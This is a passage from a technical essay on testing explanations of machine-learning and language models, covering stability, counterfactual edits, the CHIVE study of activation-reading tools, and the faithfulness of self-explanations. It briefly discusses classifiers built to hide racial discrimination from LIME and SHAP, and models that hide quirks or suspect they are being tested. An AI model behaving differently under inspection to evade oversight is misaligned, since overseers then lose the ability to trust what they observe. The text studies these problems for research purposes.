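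They looked for such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then tested them on unusual or altered inputs. In all four areas, models with equivalent held-out performance behaved differently on these tests. The systems date from 2020 or earlier, but the argument applies whenever the training data leave several good solutions open.

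A rule that changes with the seed can still be true of one model. In the small example, "x₁ matters more than x₂" is true of the model with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and someone about to use that model needs to know it. The rule's absence from the other model shows only that the data did not favor the rule, so the rule is poor evidence about the phenomenon.

The method that extracts a rule can have a seed too. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It learns to rebuild that activity as a sum of a few features from a long list, and researchers then try to interpret each feature, for example as "text about medicine". Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several of these networks on the same language model and the same text, changing only the seed. When the autoencoders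 had about 131,000 features and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They found similar disagreement in three language models, and it was worse for one popular autoencoder design than for an older one.

The language model was identical each time, so the differences must come from the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a list of features is a useful way to break up the model's activity, but that we shouldn't read it as a complete list of the features the model uses. That conclusion is well supported, but the other 70% may still be genuine features rather than artefacts. If each run had drawn 131,000 features at random from a pool of about 437,000 genuine ones, two runs would also share 30%. Testing whether the model uses a particular feature would require changing that feature inside the model.

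### Changing what should not matter

In a test of the second kind, the model stays fixed and its inputs change. Someone might replace "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review and check that a program still rates the review as equally positive. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it means to pass. Let Z be the thing that shouldn't matter, such as the type of food, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z and nothing else had been different. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

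f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Despite the word "counterfactual", this is a requirement of perturbation stability, because the output should stay the same.

Nobody observes the same review written about two types of food. For some features, an editor can approximate such a pair by swapping a word, but it is hard to change a document's whole tone while keeping everything else the same. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for signs of invariance in unedited data. They found that which sign to look for depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

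Suppose a program reads film reviews and predicts whether the reviewer liked the film. The reviewer's opinion is the label, and it causes the text, because reviewers write what they think. The film's genre also affects the text, and the program should ignore that influence. If reviewers liked 70% of the romantic comedies in the data and 40% of the horror films, a perfect program would predict "liked" at those same rates, so its predictions would correctly correlate with genre. A proper check therefore tests whether predictions are unrelated to genre *among reviewers with the same opinion*.

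Now suppose that a program reads product reviews and predicts whether other customers will vote them helpful. In this case the text causes the label. Let half of all reviews be detailed, whatever their tone. Most of the positive reviews are about books, and people who buy books vote generously. The invented percentages of reviews voted helpful are:

| | Detailed | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 90% | 60% |
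| Negative reviews | 60% | 10% |

A program that labels every detailed review as helpful does not use tone. It labels half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones as helpful, so its predictions are unrelated to tone across all reviews. But among the reviews that customers voted helpful, 60% of the positive ones are detailed, compared with 86% of the negative ones, so the program would fail the check that was right for films. The check across all reviews is the right one in this case if the link between tone and votes comes from a confounder, such as the type of product. If the link comes from how people selected the reviews, the check used for films can be the right one.

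Even the correct check can't prove that a model is invariant. A program could label positive reviews as helpful if they have an even number of words, and negative reviews as helpful if they have an odd number. It would label about half of each as helpful and pass the check, yet changing a review's sentiment by replacing "great" with "bad" would reverse its prediction. Veitch and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of data that nobody has intervened on.

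They also used the checks in training, by penalizing the language model BERT when it failed them. In one experiment on reviews of clothes and shoes, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a meaningless signal that correlated with the star rating. With the penalty that suited the causal direction, changing the signal altered only 1.4% of the predicted ratings. With the wrong penalty, the figure never fell below 2.8%, and models that became less sensitive to the signal also became very inaccurate. In another experiment, the model had to predict whether a product was in the "clothing" category, and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. The wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to these swaps than it was with no penalty.

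### Rewording a question for a language model

Rewolinski and Yu recommend similar checks for people who use chatbots in their analysis. They suggest rewording a question without changing its meaning, putting it to several systems, and seeing whether the answers change in any important way. They also advise checking the answer against a reliable source, since several systems could repeat the same mistake.

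Many researchers have reported that language models' benchmark scores depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of this variation comes from the scoring. The researchers tested seven language models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with twelve different instruction templates. Common scoring methods look for exact wording or compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing. When another language model judged whether each answer was correct, scores varied much less between templates, and the ranking of the models became more consistent.

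Much of the apparent instability therefore came from the measurement. Some variation remained, though, and a language model acting as judge can make mistakes. The result also concerns average scores, which can stay the same even if rewording changes many individual answers. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with one template and a different 80 right with another, its score is unchanged, but it may have changed its answer to as many as 40 questions.

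An explanation of a model can fail a perturbation test that the model passes. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, including LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple equation to the results. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the others. Tan and colleagues added a feature that closely followed the model's output but was designed to have no effect on it, such as a bright pixel in the corner of an image. The explanations shifted towards this feature, although the model's way of deciding hadn't changed. Their proposed correction reduced the problem by only 1.8% on average in their artificial data. A rule based on such scores could therefore describe a spurious correlation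 that the model doesn't use.

### Shortcuts that every run finds

Stability under resampling does not rule out a shortcut that is strong and easy to learn. In the earlier example, the blood-test rule varied less between samples than the causal rule did.

The guarantee for stability selection doesn't cover such cases either. It limits how many predictors with a true weight of zero are selected. The best equation in that example gives the blood test a weight of one half, so selecting the test would count as correct even though it doesn't cause inflammation.

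Something similar is true of SIRUS. Bénard and colleagues prove that, as the number of records grows, it becomes almost certain to return the same list of rules for any sample from the same source. That list depends only on the patterns at that source, so at hospital A in the X-ray example, it could include a rule about the portable machine every time.

Du and colleagues varied how informative the stable and unstable features were in their simulations with if-then rules. When the unstable features were more informative, the learned models were very likely to fail in new environments. A search for the most predictive rule would also keep choosing the unstable features under these conditions, so different runs can agree most strongly on a rule when it is most misleading.

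### Real rules that look unstable

A genuine predictor can fail a stability test because it has a close substitute. Suppose two laboratories measure the same substance in each patient's blood, and the substance affects recovery. The lasso often needs only one of the two measurements. If it keeps one in about half of the samples and the other in the rest, both fall well short of a 90% cutoff. A weaker predictor with no substitute could pass. *Cluster Stability Selection* emphasizes that stability selection works only if it ranks the predictors well, and here it would rank them badly.

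Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest grouping related predictors and counting how often the procedure keeps at least one from each group. This would recover the substance in the example. But someone has to decide which predictors belong together, and correlation alone is a poor guide. Severity of infection and the blood test for inflammation also correlate, and grouping them would produce a very stable result that no longer distinguished the cause from the shortcut.

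The wording of a rule can cause the same problem. A program that can split age at any value might find "under 21.5" in one sample and "under 22" in the next. When the records give ages in whole years, both rules pick out the same patients, but a program that compares their text would count them as different. Bénard and colleagues point out that when a variable can take any value, two independent samples will essentially never give identical splits. Every ordinary tree method would then have a stability of zero. SIRUS therefore restricts the splits, and the researchers gave the other methods data with the same restriction before comparing them.

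Rounding doesn't help if the rules use different variables. On the Titanic, "paid less than £10.50" and "travelled third class" would pick out many of the same people. An analyst can instead compare rules by the cases they cover. If one rule covers 200 passengers, another covers 210, and they share 190, the formula for comparing lists gives 380/410, or 0.93. The two rules could overlap less on a ship with different fares, so treating them as one rule is safe only for data like these.

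### Choosing the changes

A rule is stable only relative to the set of changes the analyst chooses to test. Yu and Kumbier accept that this choice is subjective, and say that the trust a result deserves depends on how well the analyst can justify the choice. They ask analysts to publish their reasons so that others can object. This helps with changes that somebody considered and rejected, but readers may not notice a change that nobody thought of.

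The tester can also be wrong about what is irrelevant. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" shouldn't affect a prediction of helpfulness if customers judge reviews only by their detail. But a model that ignores the change is wrong if customers find warnings especially useful. Veitch and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which enthusiastic reviewers write longer reviews and the extra length makes the reviews more helpful. A model that is fully invariant to enthusiasm can't use the part of the length that comes from it, even if doing so would improve predictions everywhere.

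A model can become stable by ignoring its inputs. Veitch and colleagues trained a model to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Negative words such as "not" were much more common in the training data's contradictions, so they penalized reliance on those words. A moderate penalty greatly improved accuracy on the groups of sentences where those words were misleading. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair of sentences, so no rewording could change its output, even if it changed the correct answer. Accuracy on the worst group fell to zero.

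### Inputs that could not exist

Changing one feature at a time can create cases that never occur. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 120 during a heartbeat and 80 between beats. Raising only the second number to 130 gives a patient who can't exist. The model will still produce an output, but nothing in its training determined what that output should be. Two models that agree about every real patient could disagree about this one without affecting anybody.

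Text has the same problem. Swapping adjectives at random can turn a sensible review into "these terrible boots are comfortable and I wear them every day". If the prediction changes, the test doesn't show whether the new tone or the contradiction caused it.

Unrealistic inputs can also hide a real fault. LIME and SHAP both explain a model by running it on artificial inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building classifiers that discriminated by race on records that looked real but used a harmless feature on records that looked artificial. The explanations rested mostly on the artificial records, so they could hide the discrimination. Few models contain a deliberate trick like this, but any model may behave differently on inputs unlike its training data.

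One remedy is to allow only realistic changes to the input, for example by borrowing values from similar patients. This works for the blood pressure readings. But if "realistic" means "similar to the training data", the restriction can exclude the cases that would separate a shortcut from the intended rule, because those cases may be missing from the data. In the earlier experiment with Spanish code, the training passages contained no Spanish prose, even though such prose could occur. A changed input is useful to test if it could occur where people will use the model, which a computer can't determine from the training data alone.

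### Does agreement count as evidence?

The biologist Richard Levins observed in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that every mathematical model of evolution makes false simplifications. He proposed studying the same question with several models that simplify in different ways. His three models of how a species adapts to an uncertain environment all implied that it should evolve to cope with a broad range of conditions. Levins summed up the idea by writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and he called a result that several such models share *robust*.

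William Wimsatt developed the idea in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). If several methods can fail only in unrelated ways, they are unlikely to all produce the same wrong answer. With five methods that each have a 10% chance of making a particular mistake, the chance that all five make it is 1 in 100,000. Wimsatt knew that this calculation holds only if the methods are independent. He discussed several models that agreed that natural selection between groups of animals is weak, but turned out to share simplifying assumptions that favoured that answer.

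*A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (Orzack and Sober, 1993) objects that it isn't clear why agreement between false models should count in favour of what they agree on. If we know that one of the models is true, then anything they all imply must be true. But Levins started from models that are all false, so the result might come from something the models have in common that has nothing to do with nature.

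Levins replied in the same year that models of this kind share a core that biologists have reason to believe, and differ in their less certain assumptions. If a result follows from the core together with each of those assumptions in turn, and the assumptions cover all the possibilities, then it follows from the core alone. This is a good answer, but it means that robustness shows which assumptions a result depends on and the core still needs separate support.

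Fresh samples used to test a learned rule can share a data source, and therefore the same shortcuts. Suppose that a lucky pattern has a 5% chance of appearing in a fresh sample, while a true regularity and a shortcut each have a 90% chance. The chance of finding the rule in five independent samples is then about 59% if it is either a true regularity or a shortcut, and about 1 in 3 million if it is a lucky pattern. Finding it in all five almost rules out luck, but doesn't change the odds between a true regularity and a shortcut.

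Orzack and Sober's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who resamples one hospital's records and concludes that a rule is true of patients in general. It has less force when the perturbation changes whatever might have produced a false result. If two clinics measure inflammation with different chemical tests, a fault in one test need not affect the other, so a rule that holds with both is unlikely to be an artefact of either. Resampling the first clinic's records doesn't provide this check, because they all come from the same test.

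## Counterfactual edits to a model's inputs

Showing that a model uses the feature named in a rule requires a counterfactual test, which changes the feature itself. Perturbation tests can't show this. Counterfactual tests are much easier to run on a model than on patients, because an analyst can edit a record and rerun the model as often as necessary without hurting anyone, but the results are evidence only about the model.

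### The procedure

Suppose a language model reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and names the most likely illness. It answers "migraine" to this description: "I have had a strong headache since this morning, and bright light makes it worse." An analyst suspects that the remark about light is the reason. The test has six steps:

1. State the rule and the cases it covers. Here, the model diagnoses a migraine in this patient because the description mentions light.
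2. Derive what should change without the condition. The model should answer "migraine" much less often.
3. Make the smallest edit that removes the condition, which here means deleting "and bright light makes it worse".
4. Make a control edit to something that shouldn't matter under the rule, such as deleting "since this morning".
5. Decide which result would refute the rule. The analyst might require "migraine" answers to be at least 30 percentage points rarer after the test edit than after the control edit.
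6. Run the model on each version and compare the results.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so step 6 needs many responses to each version. Here are some invented results:

| Version | "Migraine" answers out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Original description | 27 |
| Without the remark about light | 6 |
| Without "since this morning" | 24 |

The test edit removed 21 "migraine" answers and the control edit removed 3. The difference is 18 out of 30, or 60 percentage points, so the rule passes the test. Without the control, the analyst couldn't tell whether the model had responded to the missing detail about light or to having less information.

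Step 5 has to come before step 6, because an analyst who sees the result first may be tempted to call a 10-point drop a partial effect, or may decide that the edit was poor if there is no drop.

Deleting a rule's condition from a description shows whether the model's answer depended on it in that case. Testing a different rule, "the model answers 'migraine' whenever a description mentions light", requires adding a remark about light to other descriptions, such as one of a sprained ankle.

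### Breaking the condition of an if-then rule

For a rule with a numerical threshold, a program can make the edit automatically. Pornprasit, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2021), in *PyExplainer*, did this for models that predict which commits, or batches of changes to a program's code, will introduce a bug. One of their example rules is

Churn > 100 ⇒ Defect

where churn measures how much code the commit changes. If a commit has a churn of 120, and churn has a standard deviation of 20 in the training data, their test replaces 120 with 80, which is one standard deviation below the threshold. For a rule with "<", it goes one standard deviation above. The model then makes a new prediction, and the researchers record whether the label changed and how far the estimated probability of a bug fell.

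The test used commits from two large software projects, OpenStack and Qt, that the models had correctly labelled as defective. With random forests, which average many decision trees, 84% of the predictions changed to "clean" in both projects. With logistic regression, 69% changed in OpenStack and 67% in Qt. The estimated probability of a bug fell by 30 percentage points for the random forests and by 22 to 28 points for logistic regression.

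The two measures can disagree. If the cutoff is 0.5, a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the label, while a much larger fall from 0.98 to 0.55 doesn't. DFKI, a German research centre that catalogues ways to evaluate explanations, describes both measures for rule-based explanations in general. It presents them as a way to tell rules that actually influence the model from merely descriptive ones.

The 84% would be stronger evidence with a control, but Pornprasit and colleagues report no edits to features outside the rule. If editing another feature by a similar amount also changed 70% of the predictions, there would be little special about churn. When a rule has two conditions, each needs its own edit. Lowering the churn is enough to break "churn above 100 and fewer than two reviewers", so a changed prediction wouldn't show that the number of reviewers matters.

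### Counterfactual simulatability

An explanation in ordinary language gives no threshold that a program could move an input across, so someone has to work out what the explanation implies. Researchers can test whether it helps people or other models predict how the model being explained will respond to altered inputs, a property they call *counterfactual simulatability*.

"The model made this mistake because it was misled by the variable names" implies that different names would prevent the mistake, whereas "the model made this mistake because it can't do arithmetic" implies that the names make no difference. Running the model once with new names would show which prediction was right. "The model made this mistake because it was confused" is a less useful explanation because it doesn't predict what new names would do.

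A fair test also needs a reader who doesn't see the explanation. If this reader predicts 70% of the results correctly and a reader with the explanation predicts 72%, the explanation has added only 2 percentage points.

### CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the search for such explanations. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

1. Run a language model on thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
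2. Have a second language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for counting the behaviour, and this question stays the same from then on.
3. Let an AI agent run 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and counts the behaviour again.
4. Have an independent judge, also a language model, score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

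One of the prompts contained a short function called randomNum(max, min), which returns

Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min

Math.random() gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. randomNum(10, 2) multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed max and min to a and b without changing the calculation, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

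That edit alone would not show whether changing the names to anything else would also have helped. The agent found that "upper" and "lower" also produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. These results support the more specific rule that Gemma relies on names that suggest a range instead of doing the arithmetic.

Many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues turn individual experiments into claims instead of treating the explanations as established facts. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 points or less, and discard everything in between.

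The wide gap makes labels less likely to result from chance. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 50 points about once in 7,000 comparisons. If the edit really lowered the rate from 65% to 35%, the measured change would fall into the gap about four times in five, so most borderline cases get no label. The researchers used only 10 responses per version for training data. At that sample size, an edit with no effect would produce a difference of at least 50 points about once in 25 comparisons.

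The false claims are not easy to spot because the agent selected each of those edits as promising enough to try, so a guesser can't do well just by rejecting implausible claims.

### Tools that read activations

Researchers often try to explain a model by examining its activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes a text. Karvonen and colleagues used their claims to test three tools for this. A sparse autoencoder lists the features that seem to be active, an activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder describes activations in words.

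The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. They then compared this estimate with those it gave when it could also use one of the tools up to five times. They repeated the test with two other language models. For 1,294 claims about Gemma, the table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher probability than a random false one.

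| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model and when the researchers allowed more uses of each tool.

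The tools did change individual predictions. In one case, a user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as coming up with famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus predicted that changing the default would make no difference. The edit removed the behaviour.

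In another case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimizing it. Given only the transcript, Opus attributed this answer to the surrounding code. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimization but never the surrounding code. Given the descriptions, Opus revised its explanation and correctly predicted that Gemma would give the same answer without the surrounding code.

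Overall, the natural-language autoencoder made Opus more likely to answer that an edit wouldn't matter. Opus's accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The descriptions Opus requested explicitly stated the causal link for only three of the 479 true claims.

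This is good evidence about the kind of question that the researchers asked. Several of them work at Anthropic, which uses such tools in its own safety reports, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. But they point out several limits:

- Anyone who can run the model can answer these questions by making the edit. People need the tools most where no clean edit exists, such as when they want to know whether a model secretly suspected that it was being tested.
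- The tools could only read activations. Changing the activations, or the prompt, would have come close to running the experiment itself.
- Nobody knows the best possible score, because some results may be unpredictable without running the edit.
- The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a model to hide a quirk. Such a quirk often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the causes in these experiments were in the prompt already.

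In a post published with the paper, Karvonen and colleagues say that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, and that the tools may detect more sophisticated ones more easily. They also note that statements about a model's beliefs often imply a counterfactual. Evidence from a tool that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed them without that belief. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as "suggestive evidence". That seems fair, since the tools didn't help predictors that could already read the transcript well.

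### Explanations that models give of their own answers

A language model can also explain its own answers. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations by inserting an adjective or adverb into a question, then checking whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the new word.

An older version of this test measured how often explanations mentioned the inserted words that changed the answer. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues instead measure the correlation between whether a word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer, and that the explanations mention 60 of these and 180 of the other 900. The older score is 60%, but the correlation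 is only 0.28. A model that repeats every question mentions every inserted word, so its explanations don't show which ones changed the answer.

Among 62 language models, larger ones tended to score higher. The researchers also compared models trained to follow instructions with models that imitated explanations written by people. Longer explanations mention more of the words that matter and more of those that don't, so the researchers took length into account and then found no clear difference between the two groups.

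Mentioning a word is a weak requirement, since the explanation could be wrong about what the word does. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether explanations help to predict new answers. They had 18 language models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted the answer to a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is

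gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the principle, though it sounded reasonable, had not determined its choice.

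The average gain does not show that models have much special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, so the replacements kept about nine-tenths of it. The drop was smaller in the other four families.

Mayne and colleagues take the remainder as evidence that models have some private access to their own reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues tested for such access differently, by training two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did after training on the same data. If private access exists, its effect is small enough that detecting it depends on the method used.

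The helpful self-explanations and the unhelpful tools may seem to conflict, but the two studies asked for different predictions and supplied different information.

| | Karvonen and colleagues | Mayne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extra information | Output of a tool that reads activations | An explanation written by a model |
| Behaviour | Unexpected responses, mostly in ordinary conversations | Yes-or-no judgements on standard datasets |
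| Altered input | A prompt edited to test a suspected cause | A record from the same dataset that differs in one or two features |
| Prediction | Whether the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs | Which answer the model will give |
| Predictors | Three of the most capable models at the time | Five less capable models, such as GPT-5 mini |

A predictor can apply the criteria in a self-explanation, such as "I considered the chest pain and the cholesterol level", directly to the next patient. A description of activations concerns one text, so the predictor has to infer the criteria. Weaker predictors may also gain more from being told the criteria. Karvonen and colleagues found some support for this when they trained models to write explanations of their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that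 were often wrong.

### Edits that change several things

Edits to text often change more than the analyst intended. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rewrite descriptions of symptoms. In one example, the model removes the sensitivity to light from "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" and produces "I feel a strong headache since this morning." The edit also adds when the headache began, so either change could explain a different diagnosis.

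Two more versions can separate them:

| | No starting time | "Since this morning" |
|---|---|---|
| Light mentioned | Original description | Add the starting time only |
| Light not mentioned | Remove the light only | Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues' edit |

If only the light matters, the model's answers should differ between the rows but not between the columns.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues have the language model check each rewrite. They accept it only if the intended concept has changed and no more than one or two others have. If a rewrite fails, the model gets up to five more attempts. This standard is reasonable for collecting many varied descriptions and working out how a model's concepts depend on one another, which is their purpose. It would be too lenient for testing one rule, since a single unintended change could be the real cause. Because the same model writes and checks the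 descriptions, it may also overlook the same difference twice.

In CHIVE, a language model compares the original and edited prompts without seeing the results, and flags edits that changed several factors. This check removed about a tenth of the claims that reached it.

### Two cues that are each sufficient

Suppose another patient mentions both sensitivity to light and zigzag lines in her vision, and the model answers "migraine" if a description contains either. Deleting either symptom alone doesn't change the answer, because the other remains. An analyst who tried only these two deletions would conclude that the model uses neither symptom, although it uses both.

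Single edits mislead in the opposite direction if the model needs both symptoms. Each deletion then removes the diagnosis completely, so each symptom looks like the whole cause. The four possible combinations tell these cases apart:

| Symptoms left in the description | Model that needs either | Model that needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Light and zigzag lines | Migraine | Migraine |
| Light only | Migraine | Other |
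| Zigzag lines only | Migraine | Other |
| Neither | Other | Other |

Testing every combination of cues quickly becomes impractical. Ten suspected cues have 1,024 combinations, so collecting 30 responses for each would take 30,720 responses. Starting from a bare description, such as "I have a headache", and adding one cue at a time requires fewer responses. This reveals any cue that is sufficient by itself but misses cues that work only together.

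A false claim in the CHIVE data therefore shows only that the model didn't need the edited feature in that prompt. The model may still rely on the same feature in another prompt that has no substitute for it. Mayne and colleagues let two features change at once partly because changing one at a time can't reveal how they interact.

### Answers that change with any rewording

Some outputs are so sensitive that almost any edit to the prompt changes them. Karvonen and colleagues mention a model that wrote a story about "Sarah" but switched to "Anna" after minor changes to the prompt. Suppose an analyst changes the setting from a rainy city to a sunny one, and the usual name changes from Sarah to Anna. This isn't evidence that the model associates Sarah with rain if changing "write a story" to "write me a story" has the same effect.

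A single control edit may leave the name unchanged by chance, so it is safer to make several. If an analyst makes 19 control edits and the test edit is no different from them, the test edit has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest change.

Karvonen and colleagues filtered out most behaviour of this kind. A language model rated how concrete each suggested cause was, and the researchers dropped the vaguer ones. Another agent then redid each remaining edit from a verbal description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and the researchers kept the claim only if the result was the same. About 90% of the claims passed this check. The filters make the labels more reliable, but they limit the study's main figures to behaviour with a clear cause. In the researchers' experience, more capable models produce less behaviour with a clear cause.

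### Edits that are too small or too large

An edit is informative if the rule and its rivals predict different results. Suppose a model's estimate of a patient's risk rises steadily with age, by one percentage point a year. Changing the age from 66 to 64 lowers the estimate by only 2 points. If the model is a language model whose outputs vary randomly, a difference that small would be hard to detect, and the analyst might wrongly decide that age is irrelevant. But the same edit is the best test of a rule that risk jumps suddenly at 65, because a steady rise and a jump predict very different results.

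Pornprasit and colleagues' choice of one standard deviation is a compromise, and they recommend that experts in the subject choose the amount.

Large changes to an input introduce questions that the explanation doesn't address. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model is asked whether a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. It answers yes and explains that the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. Someone then has to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation may be accurate, but it doesn't indicate what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, so a wrong prediction wouldn't be evidence against it. Asking whether two hummingbirds are heavier than a pea would have been a fairer test, though almost too easy.

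### What a failed prediction refutes

When an edit fails to change the output as predicted, the rule may be wrong, or another of the analyst's assumptions may be. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because scientists need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, they can deduce that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which one.

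A case from Karvonen and colleagues shows how this happens with language models. A user asked Gemma for a small model to build a chatbot with, and it recommended MiniLM, which turns sentences into lists of numbers and can't write text. One plausible rule was that Gemma had failed to account for what a chatbot does. If so, adding that the chatbot must "respond to user questions in natural language" should have changed the recommendation, but it didn't.

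The prediction also assumed that Gemma had learned that MiniLM can't generate text. If it hadn't, no reminder about chatbots could have helped, whether or not Gemma was failing to account for their purpose. The natural-language autoencoder's output showed no sign that Gemma distinguished between models that can generate text and models that can't. An analyst could check the assumption more directly by asking Gemma in a separate conversation what MiniLM can do.

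Successful predictions also depend on such assumptions. In the randomNum case, a language model counted errors by answering a fixed question about each response. It was told to count a response as free of the error if the response gave the correct range or didn't mention the range. The fall from 26 errors to 1 could therefore mean that Gemma now gave the correct range, or that it had stopped mentioning the range. Counting the correct answers separately would distinguish these two explanations.

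Duhem's problem means that an analyst who blames an assumption should test it separately, but rules can still be refuted. Nineteenth-century astronomers faced the same choice when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They blamed the assumption that they knew all the planets, worked out where another one would have to be, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, some of them again proposed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. Nobody could confirm that it existed, and Newton's theory turned out to be wrong about Mercury's orbit.

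An analyst can limit the problem by listing the test's assumptions before running it. For a prompt edit, these assumptions include that the edit removed the condition and changed nothing else important, that the model had the necessary knowledge, and that the counting method was accurate. Independent readers can check the edit, and a person can check a sample of the counts.

### Training on edited examples

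Edits that can reveal a shortcut might also remove it from the training data. In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton tried this in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. They also paid people to edit pairs of sentences in the same way, changing whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither.

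Models trained on only the original texts or only the revised ones did badly on the other set, while models trained on both did well on both. This makes sense because, in the combined data, anything the editors left alone appears equally often with each label, so a model can't use it to predict the label. For example, if a horror film's review has a positive and a negative version, the word "horror" appears once with each label.

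A weakness of this method is that a useful feature also becomes uninformative if the editors leave it alone. Suppose that many negative reviews mention walking out of the cinema, and that editors reverse a review by changing only its adjectives, so "I walked out of this dreadful film" becomes "I walked out of this wonderful film". A model trained on these pairs learns that walking out has nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion.

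Joshi and He examined this problem in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022), after other researchers had reported mixed results on data from new sources. They found that the features people edited were robust, but that training on the edits could prevent a model from learning robust features that nobody had edited. The edits could also strengthen an existing spurious correlation. For example, if editors often create a contradiction by inserting "not", that word becomes an even better predictor of contradictions. They concluded that the edits were too similar and called for ways to get people to make more varied ones.

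## Interventions inside the model

Editing an input can show which features affect a model's output, but not the steps the model takes to produce it. Suppose one network adds three numbers by finding a + b and then adding c, while another finds b + c and then adds a. Both give the same answer to every sum, so a researcher could not tell them apart by editing the numbers. The researcher has to change values inside the network to test a claim about its steps.

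### Swapping a value between two runs

An *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another:

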